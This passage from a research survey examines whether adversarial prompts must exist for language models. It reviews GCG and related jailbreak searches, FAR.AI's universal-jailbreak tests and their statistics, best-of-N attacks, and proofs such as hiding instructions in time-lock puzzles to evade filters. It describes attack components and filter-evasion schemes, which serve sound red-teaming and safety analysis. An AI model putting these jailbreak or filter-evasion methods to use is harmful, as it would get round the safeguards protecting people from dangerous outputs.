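Carlini and colleagues conjecture that a better text search may be able to make a model produce harmful output despite its training. They reason that attacks with pictures show that some embeddings lead to harmful output, and that the GPT-2 test shows that existing programs miss text prompts that work.

The first reason does not prove that a harmful text prompt exists. The pictures prove that some sequence of embeddings makes the model produce the harmful text, but a text prompt requires such a sequence made up entirely of token embeddings, which form a finite set. Suppose an embedding is a single number, the harmful ones lie between 2 and 3, and the vocabulary has tokens at 0, 1 and 5. A picture that the model converts to 2.5 will work, but no token will, and replacing 2.5 with the nearest token gives 1, which is harmless. Even a surjectivity theorem, which proves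 that every output can be produced by some embedding sequence, would not prove that a text prompt can produce the harmful text.

Harmful embeddings that match no text are common. Zou and colleagues found it relatively easy to attack a model by optimising embeddings directly, but noted that the resulting vectors typically correspond to no token string. If nearly every model is vulnerable to an attacker who can choose arbitrary embeddings, we can learn little from a successful embedding attack about whether the model is also vulnerable to text.

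The difference between 8% with text and 100% with pictures could have two causes. Pictures may be easier to search, in which case a better method of searching text would close much of the difference. Or pictures may give the attacker inputs that text cannot imitate. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 adjustable numbers, while the text attacker chose 30 tokens. The GPT-2 test is evidence that poor searching accounts for part of the difference, but it used a different model and different targets.

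### The conjecture after GCG

Zou and colleagues, whose team included Carlini and Nasr, confirmed the conjecture a month later, when GCG found text prompts that made Vicuna-7B comply with nearly every harmful request. The argument from pictures is therefore no longer needed for this model, but it is still incomplete for any model on which adversarial pictures work and text searches fail.

A better program only partly explains the change. AutoPrompt, from 2020, did nearly as well as GCG on those requests, so a program strong enough for that task already existed when Carlini and colleagues ran their experiment. They did not test AutoPrompt, and they used a different task, which required a particular toxic phrase, whereas Zou and colleagues accepted any real attempt to comply. Zou and colleagues suggest that earlier work lagged partly because it concentrated on fooling text classifiers, where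 the main difficulty is changing the text without changing its correct label.

Getting a model to produce an exact string is harder than getting it to comply with a request. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) adapted AutoDAN, an effective jailbreaking program, to elicit exact harmful strings from Vicuna 7B, but the adapted version succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. The paper's own program reached 79.1% on the same model. AutoDAN's failure therefore did not mean that no such prompts existed, and prompts may also have existed for many of the phrases that ARCA and GBDA could not get from Vicuna in 2023.

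### Later tests with known solutions

Carlini and colleagues proposed their test as a minimum requirement for any attack used to evaluate a model. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the GPT-2 cases with GCG or its successors, but researchers have since compared search programs on other problems with known solutions.

Planting a trigger in a model guarantees that a working prompt exists. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, entrants received models with secret trigger phrases, along with the strings those triggers produce, and had to reconstruct the triggers. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), many entrants could make the models produce the strings nearly 100% of the time. But their prompts rarely resembled the planted ones: the best similarity score was about 0.17, against 0.14 for random guesses. *Trojan Detection in Large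 Language Models* (2024) calls such prompts unintended triggers and reports that they are difficult to tell from the planted ones. These entrants would have passed under the rule that Carlini and colleagues used, which counts any working prompt. The strings may have been easy to obtain because the models had learned to produce them, so a method that does well on planted cases may not do as well on an ordinary model.

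A second contest, described in *Competition Report* (2024), gave less favourable results. It used five chat models, each with a planted suffix that made it answer harmful questions. Twelve teams each submitted one suffix per model, and a separate model scored how harmful the replies were. Only one of the 60 suffixes produced more harmful replies than the planted suffix, although some teams came very close to the planted text.

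A stronger search sometimes finds a solution that a weaker one missed. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) ran the search program BEAST on 20 test cases against a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist hidden instructions. BEAST succeeded in none of them when run directly on the finished model, but in 16 (80%) when it started from suffixes from earlier stages of the model's training, so at least 16 cases had a solution that the direct search had missed. Kim and colleagues also had to choose a starting point by hand for one of their models. They started GCG from a readable instruction to say "purple" in odd capitals, repeated until it filled 200 tokens.

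*Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents write new search programs, comes closest to rerunning the test with newer methods. It compares 33 published methods, including ARCA, GBDA and GCG, on five open models. Each method searches for a 15-token prompt that makes the model output a target string of ten random tokens. Such a prompt should exist because 15 tokens have room for the target and an instruction to repeat it, although this is a general argument that was not confirmed with a working prompt for each target.

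*Claudini* reports each method's loss instead of a pass rate, so its results are not directly comparable with ARCA's 11.1%. With the same compute limit, GCG reached a lower average loss than ARCA, and ARCA a lower one than GBDA. The best programs written by the agents did better on average than all 33 published methods. One agent found that it could start the search from the target text. The researchers excluded this shortcut from their main comparison because it bypasses the search problem, but it brought the loss close to zero on the model where they measured it. The published methods had missed those prompts, though a person could have thought of the same trick.

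## What can be concluded when a search finds nothing

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the safeguards of AI systems, reported running the same 1,500 attacks against leading models from four companies. The attacks included 448 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two models may have no universal jailbreaks, or they may have some that are too rare to turn up in 1,500 attempts or that this kind of search cannot find. The results can be used to estimate an upper bound on how common universal jailbreaks are among attacks like FAR.AI's, but they cannot show that there are none.

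### How FAR.AI searched

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built the attacks from 67 components, adapted mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three carry the harmful request, for example as the missing part of an invented technical manual that the model has to fill in. The others add a persona, a fake earlier conversation in which the model complied, an encoding such as Base64, or a fixed follow-up message. The components can form more than 100 million valid attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced tester assembled another 500.

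An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. Each of the five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber) had 72 requests. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on 8 requests per domain. They dropped it from a domain if it failed on more than half, and repeated the check with 24 other requests before using the full set. An attack that works on exactly 75% of requests would pass both checks about 97% of the time, so the checks discard few universal jailbreaks.

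| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The search also found none for two slightly older models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

A score can be zero even when an attack succeeded on some requests. An attack that worked on 50 of the 72 requests in a domain would give 50 adversarial prompts, but it would not count toward the score because it fell short of the 75% threshold.

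Errors in judging the replies could also hide universal jailbreaks. An automated judge decided which attacks had worked, and people who checked 600 of its decisions found that it had missed 23.6% of the real successes. If that rate held for every attack, one would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The judge probably misses fewer successes when an attack is strong, since 448 attacks reached 75% on Grok 4.5. People also read 100 replies each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and, after a second review, found no successes. This suggests that the judge's mistakes do not explain the zero for GPT-5.5, but the check did not include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

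### What a thousand failures prove

Let p be the fraction of random attacks that are universal jailbreaks for a given model. If n attacks are drawn independently, the chance that all of them miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A search of 1,000 attempts has a 5% chance of finding nothing if the true success rate is about 0.3%. At higher rates the chance is smaller, so statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of attempts.

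| True rate of universal jailbreaks | Chance that 1,000 attacks find none | Chance that 10,000 attacks find none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.3% | 5% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% | 99% |

If one random attack in a thousand were a universal jailbreak, FAR.AI's random search would still have had a 37% chance of finding nothing. A search of ten thousand attacks would almost certainly have found one. The number of attacks needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the jailbreaks, so showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in a million is a universal jailbreak would take about three million attacks, all of them unsuccessful.

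The 0.3% bound also allows for many jailbreaks. FAR.AI's components form more than 100 million attacks, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The evidence is even weaker for any single way of presenting the request. The program spread its 1,000 attacks evenly over the 23 components that carry the request, so each was tried about 43 times. Finding nothing in 43 attempts shows only that the success rate for that component is probably below 7%.

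The bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those tested. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. Each comparison used the same model, components and judge, and differed only in how the components were combined. A rate below 0.3% for random attacks is therefore compatible with a much higher rate for attacks an expert would choose.

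The expert's 500 attacks also failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is useful evidence that these models resist skilled combinations of the same components. But the rule of three can't be used to put an upper bound of 0.6% on the success rate, because one person chose the attacks rather than drawing them at random from a larger population.

Timm and colleagues found that the expert's attacks did best in the same models and domains as the random ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93. They conclude that expertise makes attacks on existing weak points more effective but does not uncover new kinds of weakness. If so, a low success rate for random attacks would be a good sign that a model resists experts too. However, the correlation is based on only ten combinations of model and domain, all from the two weak models, and the expert used the same 67 components as the program. Someone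 with a different technique might find a weakness that no attack built from these components can exploit.

### What the cost figures mean

The $58 and $278 figures are averages over the random search. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who tests one attack at a time, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred requests and stops at the first success. After correcting for near-duplicate attacks, they estimated $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Neither range includes biology, where the random search found nothing on either model. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 extracted harmful information in every domain, but the full report lists no universal jailbreak for that model in biology.

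Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to get the figure of $14,200. They assumed the highest success rate compatible with finding nothing, and calculated what a search would cost at that rate. They describe the result as 95% confidence that an attacker must spend at least $14,200. That claim is too strong, because the calculation gives a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker can spend much less. At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker needs about 333 attempts on average, but 26% of attackers would succeed within the first 100.

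The figure is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. It therefore reflects how far FAR.AI searched and cannot be used to rank the models for which the search found nothing. It also assumes an attacker who has FAR.AI's software and combines its components at random. FAR.AI warns that the result is "not a certificate of safety" and says it held back some attacks.

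### A different search of the same model

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published July 9, reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its testing. Its staff often needed only hours to develop one. Some also worked when the model carried out long tasks on its own, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing programs to exploit them. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol the week after the card was published and found no universal jailbreaks.

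| | FAR.AI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Released model, week of July 13 | Versions that OpenAI kept improving between rounds |
| Access | Ordinary developer access | Reasoning of the safety monitor, exact policy wording, live classifier labels |
| Domain | Cyber and four weapons domains, in chat | Jailbreaks reported in cyber, including long tasks |
| Method | 1,500 attacks fixed in advance | Several rounds, with feedback from the safeguards |
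| Result | No universal jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

These results do not contradict each other. Before the launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that the institute had reported, so those jailbreaks may no longer have been effective on the version that FAR.AI tested. FAR.AI's attacks also could not adapt to what the safeguards did. A jailbreak that depends on some other technique would not be among FAR.AI's 100 million combinations.

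OpenAI points out that real attackers could not see the monitor's reasoning or the classifier labels. OpenAI may also suspend accounts that repeatedly attempt dangerous tasks. Both obstacles make a jailbreak harder to find, but they don't affect whether one exists. An adversarial prompt is an ordinary string of text, so once someone has found it, it works the same way for a user who has never seen the monitor.

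The institute showed that GPT-5.6 Sol had universal jailbreaks during testing, even with its safeguards on. The evidence that the released version has them is indirect. The institute expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks, and OpenAI thinks any model is likely to have some.

There was a similar disagreement over GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks when it tested the model in the week of June 29. But according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute had earlier found one for cyber requests after six hours of work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, and the institute could not verify the final fix. FAR.AI may therefore have missed a working jailbreak, or the earlier jailbreak may no longer have worked on the model it tested. FAR.AI's attacks worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this doesn't show that they would find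 a jailbreak on a well-defended model that has one. Testing that would require a case with a known solution, like those that Carlini and colleagues built for GPT-2.

The time an expert needs to break a system measures its resistance to attack more directly than a count of failed attacks does. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, that its testers had broken every system they tried. This took about 10 minutes for some harmful content and 5 hours for biological misuse. For some models, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Safeguards can therefore become much harder to break even while testers still succeed every time.

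Time and computing power are hard to compare across methods. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At first, the best jailbreak it found got the model to solve 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks, with all safeguards on. After OpenAI added more protections, that jailbreak solved 0%. The institute's testers also found universal jailbreaks, often within hours. So even when one method uses a very large search, another may succeed with a much smaller one.

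### Attackers who learn from failure

The rule of three assumes that each attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution. An attacker who bases each prompt on the previous reply violates this assumption.

Suppose a jailbreak needs the right persona, the right encoding and the right follow-up message, with 100 options for each. One combination in a million works, so 1,000 random attempts would find nothing 99.9% of the time. But if the replies reveal when a single part is right, an attacker can find the parts one at a time, in at most 300 attempts. The fraction of working combinations is the same in both cases, so a bound on that fraction does not limit what an attacker who learns from the replies can do.

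This advantage depends on learning from failed attempts. If every wrong combination produced the same refusal, the adaptive attacker in this example would do no better than someone trying combinations in random order. The live classifier labels gave the institute's testers much more information than an ordinary user gets, but an ordinary user can still see whether the model refuses outright, gives a vague answer or answers part of the question.

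*aiXamine* (2026), a set of automated safety tests, shows how much the choice of attack can matter. One test uses a collection of existing jailbreak techniques, and another uses PAIR, a program in which one language model rewrites its prompt in response to the target's reply. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores indicating more resistance.

| Model | Existing jailbreak techniques | PAIR |
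|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.72 | 99 |
| Claude-4.5 | 99.52 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.10 | 38 |
| GPT-5 | 98.82 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.90 | 20 |

Claude-4.5 and Grok 4.1 look equally robust against fixed attacks, but PAIR, an adaptive attack, succeeds far more often on Grok 4.1. Qwen3.5-27B resisted both the fixed attacks and PAIR, so adaptive attacks do not always succeed. But a model's resistance to PAIR is only weak evidence that it would resist other adaptive attacks.

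Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI left out all methods that adjust an attack to the target's replies, including GCG, because running them for every request would have taken too much compute. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for the models on which their search found nothing.

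### Estimating rates too low to observe

When sampling finds no adversarial prompts, the result doesn't show whether their rate is one in a billion or one in a trillion. Estimating such low rates without billions of samples requires other information about the model. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several ways to do this on small transformers with one, two and four layers. The methods estimated how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next, given random prompts from eight sources, such as hexadecimal characters or English words.

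The researchers measured reference rates by running about 4.3 billion random prompts for each model and source of prompts, then picked tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would produce even the most common of these tokens less than once on average. The reference rates are imperfect because a token with a rate of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

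One approach, importance sampling, draws prompts from a different distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the difference. Suppose the output occurs exactly when a certain token is in the prompt, and that token normally appears in one in a million prompts. If the researcher makes it appear in half of the prompts, about 50 of every 100 will produce the output. Each of those is weighted by 10⁻⁶ / 0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the estimated rate is 50 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ / 100, which is the correct one in a million.

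The researcher has to know which prompts make the output more likely in order to build the new distribution. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find them, and one of the two versions of their method chooses token swaps with a technique they adapted from GCG. If the search misses these prompts, the estimate will usually be much too low or zero. Importance sampling can therefore measure how common adversarial prompts are once a search has found them, but it cannot show that a failed search missed nothing.

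The other approach, activation extrapolation, does not need an example of the rare output. In the main version, Wu and Hilton ran the model on ordinary random prompts and recorded the vector from which it computes the next-token probabilities. They split each vector into two parts, then combined the first part from every prompt with the second part from every other prompt. With 65,536 prompts, this produced about 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and they counted how many would lead to the rare output.

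Mixing the two parts works if they vary independently, but the method only ensures that they are uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies this as a source of bias. For example, suppose the first part is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second part is its square. The parts are uncorrelated, but a first part of 0 never occurs with a second part of 1. Mixing would create that combination 22% of the time. In other cases, mixing can make a real combination look rarer than it is, so the estimate is not an upper bound.

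Both approaches did better than plain sampling in Wu and Hilton's tests, and importance sampling generally did better than activation extrapolation. They scored an estimate q of a true rate p by the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero when the estimate is exact. An estimate that is ten times too low gets a loss of 6.7, while one that is ten times too high gets 1.4. This suits safety work, where underestimating a danger is usually the worse mistake. The methods often returned zero, for which the loss is undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the results with a formula fitted to minimise the loss. That fit used the true rates, which nobody has for rare behaviour in a large chat model.

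Their tests were also far simpler than the search for jailbreaks. The prompts were made of independently drawn tokens, and the unwanted output was a single token. Wu and Hilton still think activation extrapolation is worth developing, because a good estimate would let developers train a model to make a bad output less likely without first finding a prompt that causes it. Such an estimate would not be proven, unlike the probability bounds in the section on what has been proved about prompts to language models.

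### Forecasting from a small sample

A developer may want to know how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, which involves far more queries than any test. In 2025 work on rare behaviours, Jones and colleagues forecast this from the elicitation probabilities of a sample of queries, meaning the chance that each query produces an unwanted reply. These probabilities are informative even when no unwanted reply has occurred. A query with a probability of one in 1,000 is more worrying than one with a probability of one in a billion, although a single try of either would probably produce no unwanted reply.

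The forecast extrapolates from the largest elicitation probabilities in the sample using extreme-value statistics, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a shorter record. Suppose the largest probability is one in a million among 100 queries, one in 100,000 among 1,000 queries, and one in 10,000 among 10,000 queries. If the pattern continues, the largest probability among a million queries will be about one in 100.

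The pattern in a small sample may not continue, because the sample can miss a separate group of dangerous queries that follows a different trend, and queries may change after release. Jones and colleagues suggest testing how well the extreme-value distribution fits, adding uncertainty estimates and updating the forecast during deployment. They also discuss using optimisation to search for rare behaviour, which relies on different assumptions about what future users will do. Combining the two methods is sensible because a forecast covers queries like those in the sample and an optimised search can reach others.

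OpenAI made a more direct forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol by having it rewrite the last reply in real past conversations with GPT-5.5, then using an automated judge to look for policy violations. It estimated that about 8.6 per 100,000 replies would break its rule on harassment. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and compared the results with the rates in actual use. The median error was a factor of 1.2, and the errors were larger for rarer violations.

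This forecast excludes the extra safeguards around the model, and OpenAI cautions that its labels may be imprecise for rare violations. The forecast describes what ordinary users will encounter and does not measure an attacker's chance of success.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also make many small changes to a refused prompt and try each version. This method, best-of-N jailbreaking, comes from a 2024 paper by Hughes and others. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that N tries all fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as for a random search. But p differs between requests, so using its average for a group of requests can be badly misleading.

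Suppose half the requests have a 10% chance of success per try and the other half have a 0.1% chance, for an average of 5.05%.

| Tries per request | Requests still refused, mixed group | Requests still refused if all had the average chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 67% | 60% |
| 100 | 45% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 18% | practically 0 |

A search finds adversarial prompts for the easy requests within the first hundred tries, and how quickly it succeeds on the rest depends on how hard they are. Predicting the results of more tries therefore depends on how many requests are very hard, which a short test measures least accurately.

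Earlier studies found that success appeared to follow a power law. If the fraction of requests still refused follows such a law, every tenfold increase in tries shrinks it by the same factor. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes this with a model in which the logarithm of each request's chance of success roughly follows a bell curve. In this model, the fraction still refused falls increasingly faster than it would under a power law. Biroli fitted the model to results from up to 100 tries and found that it predicted the results for 10,000 tries.

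The difference matters for a developer who runs a short test. With the values that Biroli fitted for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, his formula gives 37% of requests still refused after 100 tries and about 0.4% after 10,000. A power law that continues the trend at 100 tries would give about 4% after 10,000, so the developer would overestimate the number of requests still refused by a factor of nine.

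Biroli tested five open models with at most 9 billion parameters, on up to 400 harmful requests. Most of his experiments added random noise to the embeddings, which a user who can only enter text cannot do, but he reports that the structure of his statistical model also held when he changed individual characters. He set the amount of noise so that typical success rates were between 1% and 5% per try. The models with the strongest safeguards may have rates far below that, and he has not shown that the same curve applies to them. His formula also does not cover attacks that learn from earlier attempts, such as GCG and PAIR.

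The formula cannot identify requests that will never succeed, because it assigns every request a chance of success above zero. Biroli treated a request that failed on every try as one that had not succeeded yet. That is reasonable for predicting how many requests will succeed, but the data would look the same if some of the failed requests had no chance of success.

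## Arguments that adversarial prompts must exist

Failing to find an adversarial prompt does not show that none exists, so several researchers have tried to prove from the architecture or training of language models that such prompts must exist. All of these arguments need a premise that excludes a model that answers every prompt with "I don't know", because such a model would have no adversarial prompts. The premise may be that the model is useful, that it has retained harmful knowledge from its training data, or that its network has a certain architecture.

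The counterexample also provides a test for proofs that adversarial prompts must exist. If every step of a proof applies equally to a model that always refuses, either the proof contains a mistake or its conclusion is about something other than prompts.

### Harmful behaviour that training has made rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of two components:

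P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ is badly behaved, P₊ is well behaved, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has entered a prompt. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem has three premises:

- The weight α is above zero.
- After every possible prompt, the next sentence from P₋ has an average score of at most γ, a negative number.
- The components stay distinguishable. For each new sentence that P₋ writes, the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under P₋ and P₊ is more than β on average.

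The proof then uses Bayes' rule. After a prompt s, the odds that the model continues as the bad component are

α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s).

If the prompt reads like the work of P₋, each sentence multiplies these odds by roughly e^β. A long enough prompt can therefore outweigh any α above zero, after which the model writes almost exactly as P₋ would. To bring the average score of the next sentence to within δ of γ, a prompt needs at most

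(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/δ) + ln 4)

sentences. With β = 5 and δ = 0.1, a component with a weight of one in a billion takes five sentences to bring out. If training makes it a thousand times rarer, seven are enough. For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that β lies between 5 and 20 and ln(1/α) between 18 and 30, so these values are plausible.

Common defences lengthen the adversarial prompt an attacker needs but don't rule it out. If the developer starts the conversation with a fixed instruction to behave well, the required prompt length grows in proportion to the length of the instruction. If the system generates n replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs (ln n)/β more sentences, which is about 1.4 for a thousand replies when β is 5.

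Wolf and colleagues could not extract the components of a real model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for P₋. When prompted with text from the copy, the original model began to behave badly after roughly three sentences, close to what their formula predicted.

According to the paper's abstract, within this framework a prompt can bring out any behaviour that has a nonzero probability. But a typical language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so the argument must depend mostly on the other two premises. The requirement that P₋ stay bad after every prompt is especially demanding. If a model writes a bad sentence with a probability of one in a billion, whatever came before, then no prompt can raise that probability, and the abstract's claim fails for this model.

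This model does not contradict the theorem, because it has no component of the required kind. If bad sentences score −1 and all others +1, P₋ must write a bad sentence more than half the time at every step, so it would write n bad sentences in a row with a probability above 1/2ⁿ. The whole model does so with a probability of (10⁻⁹)ⁿ, which must be at least α times the probability under P₋. So α must be below (2 × 10⁻⁹)ⁿ for every n, which is impossible for a positive number.

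Real language models adapt to their context, which is why the experiment on Llama worked. The theorem shows that training that only makes a persistent bad component rarer will not remove adversarial prompts, but it does not show that all training must leave such a component. Wolf and colleagues leave how real models decompose to future work.

### Harmful replies that training leaves in place

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) assumes that the attacker can change only the wording of a request, whereas the attacker in the previous argument can write anything. It splits each prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, such as "Tell me how to" or an invented scenario in which no rules apply. The concept determines which replies make sense, and the query affects only how likely each of them is.

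Their first result concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. The model's error on a prompt is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the true distribution give to any set of replies. If a fraction a of the training prompts contain a harmful concept, and the model's average error over all prompts is at most r, then its average error on the harmful prompts is at most r/a. For example, if 1% of the prompts are harmful and the overall error is 0.001, the error on harmful prompts is at most 0.1. A model that imitates its training data well will therefore also imitate the harmful part, unless that part is very small.

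The second result concerns the model after safety training. Su and colleagues assume that this training does not eliminate the harmful replies, that nearly all of the model's possible replies make sense for the concept, and that the model does not give every request the same response. For a concept with n possible replies, the model's behaviour is a list of n probabilities, which one can picture as a point in n-dimensional space. Safety training is meant to move the point into a region where safe replies have most of the probability, and an attacker moves it again by rewording the query.

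The proof adapts a technique from research on image classifiers to put an upper limit on the volume of the points from which an attacker cannot succeed. In a space with many dimensions, this volume can be tiny because most of a shape's volume lies close to its surface. In a ball with 1,000 dimensions, for example, the outermost 1% of the radius contains 99.996% of the volume. Su and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks cannot be prevented if their assumptions hold.

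Assuming that harmful replies survive safety training is close to assuming that adversarial prompts must exist. In experiments cited to support this assumption, researchers obtained harmful replies to plain requests just by changing the decoding settings. This shows that the tested models had kept such replies, but not that every safety-trained model must. Arguments from volume describe a typical model drawn from some distribution, whereas safety training is meant to produce an atypical one. A model whose probabilities lie close to the harmful region is still safe if no actual prompt moves them into it.

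Despite the result, Su and colleagues propose a small change to the standard training method. They report that it made models more resistant when tested on two collections of harmful requests, without making them less helpful.

### Prompts that a fast filter cannot detect

Many products check prompts with a separate filter before the model sees them. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to show that for some models no such filter can work. They require the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, because a filter that rejected everything would be perfectly safe. The innocent prompts must also be varied, because otherwise a filter could store a list of them and reject everything else.

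Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the best-known example, the solver must find the remainder when a huge power of 2 is divided by N, a product of two large primes. Anyone can calculate it by squaring repeatedly, and cryptographers believe there is no faster way without knowing the primes. The puzzle's maker knows them and can take a shortcut. For example, if N = 77, squaring 2 ten times gives 2 to the power 1,024. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can replace the exponent with its remainder after division by 6 × 10 = 60, which is 4, and get 2⁴ = 16. Everyone else has to do all ten squarings, getting the remainders 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and so on, and also ends at 16.

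The attack hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in ordinary-looking text:

1. A language model that writes innocent prompts makes random choices between words. The attacker replaces the random numbers behind these choices with the digits of the puzzle, which look random.
2. The resulting prompt reads like any other innocent prompt.
3. The target model works out from the words which numbers produced them, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction.
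4. A filter that runs for much less time than the model cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

If the attacker and the model share a secret key, Ball and colleagues need only a weaker cryptographic assumption, and their result covers much more powerful filters, including any that runs in polynomial time. They reach the same conclusion about filters when the model has a public key that the filter also knows.

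Another theorem covers filters that check a model's output. For every model, there is a second model and a standard of harm for which no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs. This matters only where harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to determine, such as when the rule bans the exact word "purple".

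These results do not prove that any existing chatbot has adversarial prompts. Ball and colleagues construct a model that obeys hidden instructions, then prove that filters cannot detect the prompts containing them. They acknowledge that this model may be contrived, but point out that seemingly artificial weaknesses have led to real attacks before. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum blockchain contracts that had looked like a theoretical curiosity before someone used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016.

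The main theorem also requires the filter to be much faster than the model, because a filter with as much computing time could solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues consider such a filter impractical, since it would need as much computation as the model and the filter's own alignment would be in question. But the theorem doesn't rule out the model itself solving the puzzle, recognising the instruction as harmful and refusing. They conclude that safety has to come from inside the model, which leaves open whether a model can be free of adversarial prompts.

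### An incompleteness argument about guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the broadest claim. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, his proof in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* shows that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt makes the AI disregard them. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) bases the argument on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

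Vassilev considers a policy that blocks infinitely many prompts and a checker that verifies proofs of statements about them. For a blocked prompt x and a number n, he takes the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n". This is true of some blocked prompts, because only finitely many algorithms have length n or less. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of the statement for some x. A program could then go through all blocked prompts and all proofs until it found a proof that the checker accepts, and output that x. The program consists of a fixed part plus the number n, and writing down a number as large as a million takes only 20 bits, so for large n the program is shorter than n. It would therefore output an x that no program of that length can output, which is a contradiction. So for large n the checker can never verify the statement, even where it is true.

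This part is a standard result about the limits of proof. Vassilev concludes from it that some adversarial prompts evade any policy. That does not follow, because the unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that output x, not whether x gets past the guardrails. The proof takes x from the set of blocked prompts, so the policy has already blocked it.

A policy that blocks every prompt shows the gap. It blocks infinitely many prompts, so each step of the proof applies and the checker still cannot verify some true statements about program length, yet no prompt gets through. Vassilev assumes only that AI systems compute, and so claims greater generality than earlier work, including that of Wolf and colleagues, which he criticises for its strong assumptions. But a system that always refuses also computes, so his assumption cannot be enough to prove that adversarial prompts exist.

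A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which accept only prompts up to a certain length. If n is so large that short algorithms can output every blocked prompt, the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in this case because the checker does not verify the statement, but a checker should not verify false statements. Real systems accept too many possible prompts for anyone to check them all, but this limit is unrelated to incompleteness.

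Vassilev's practical advice does not depend on the proof. He recommends searching continually for new adversarial prompts, updating the guardrails against each one, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. His conclusion may also be true of today's chatbots, but the evidence for that comes from searches for adversarial prompts rather than from the proof.

### Reaching every embedding

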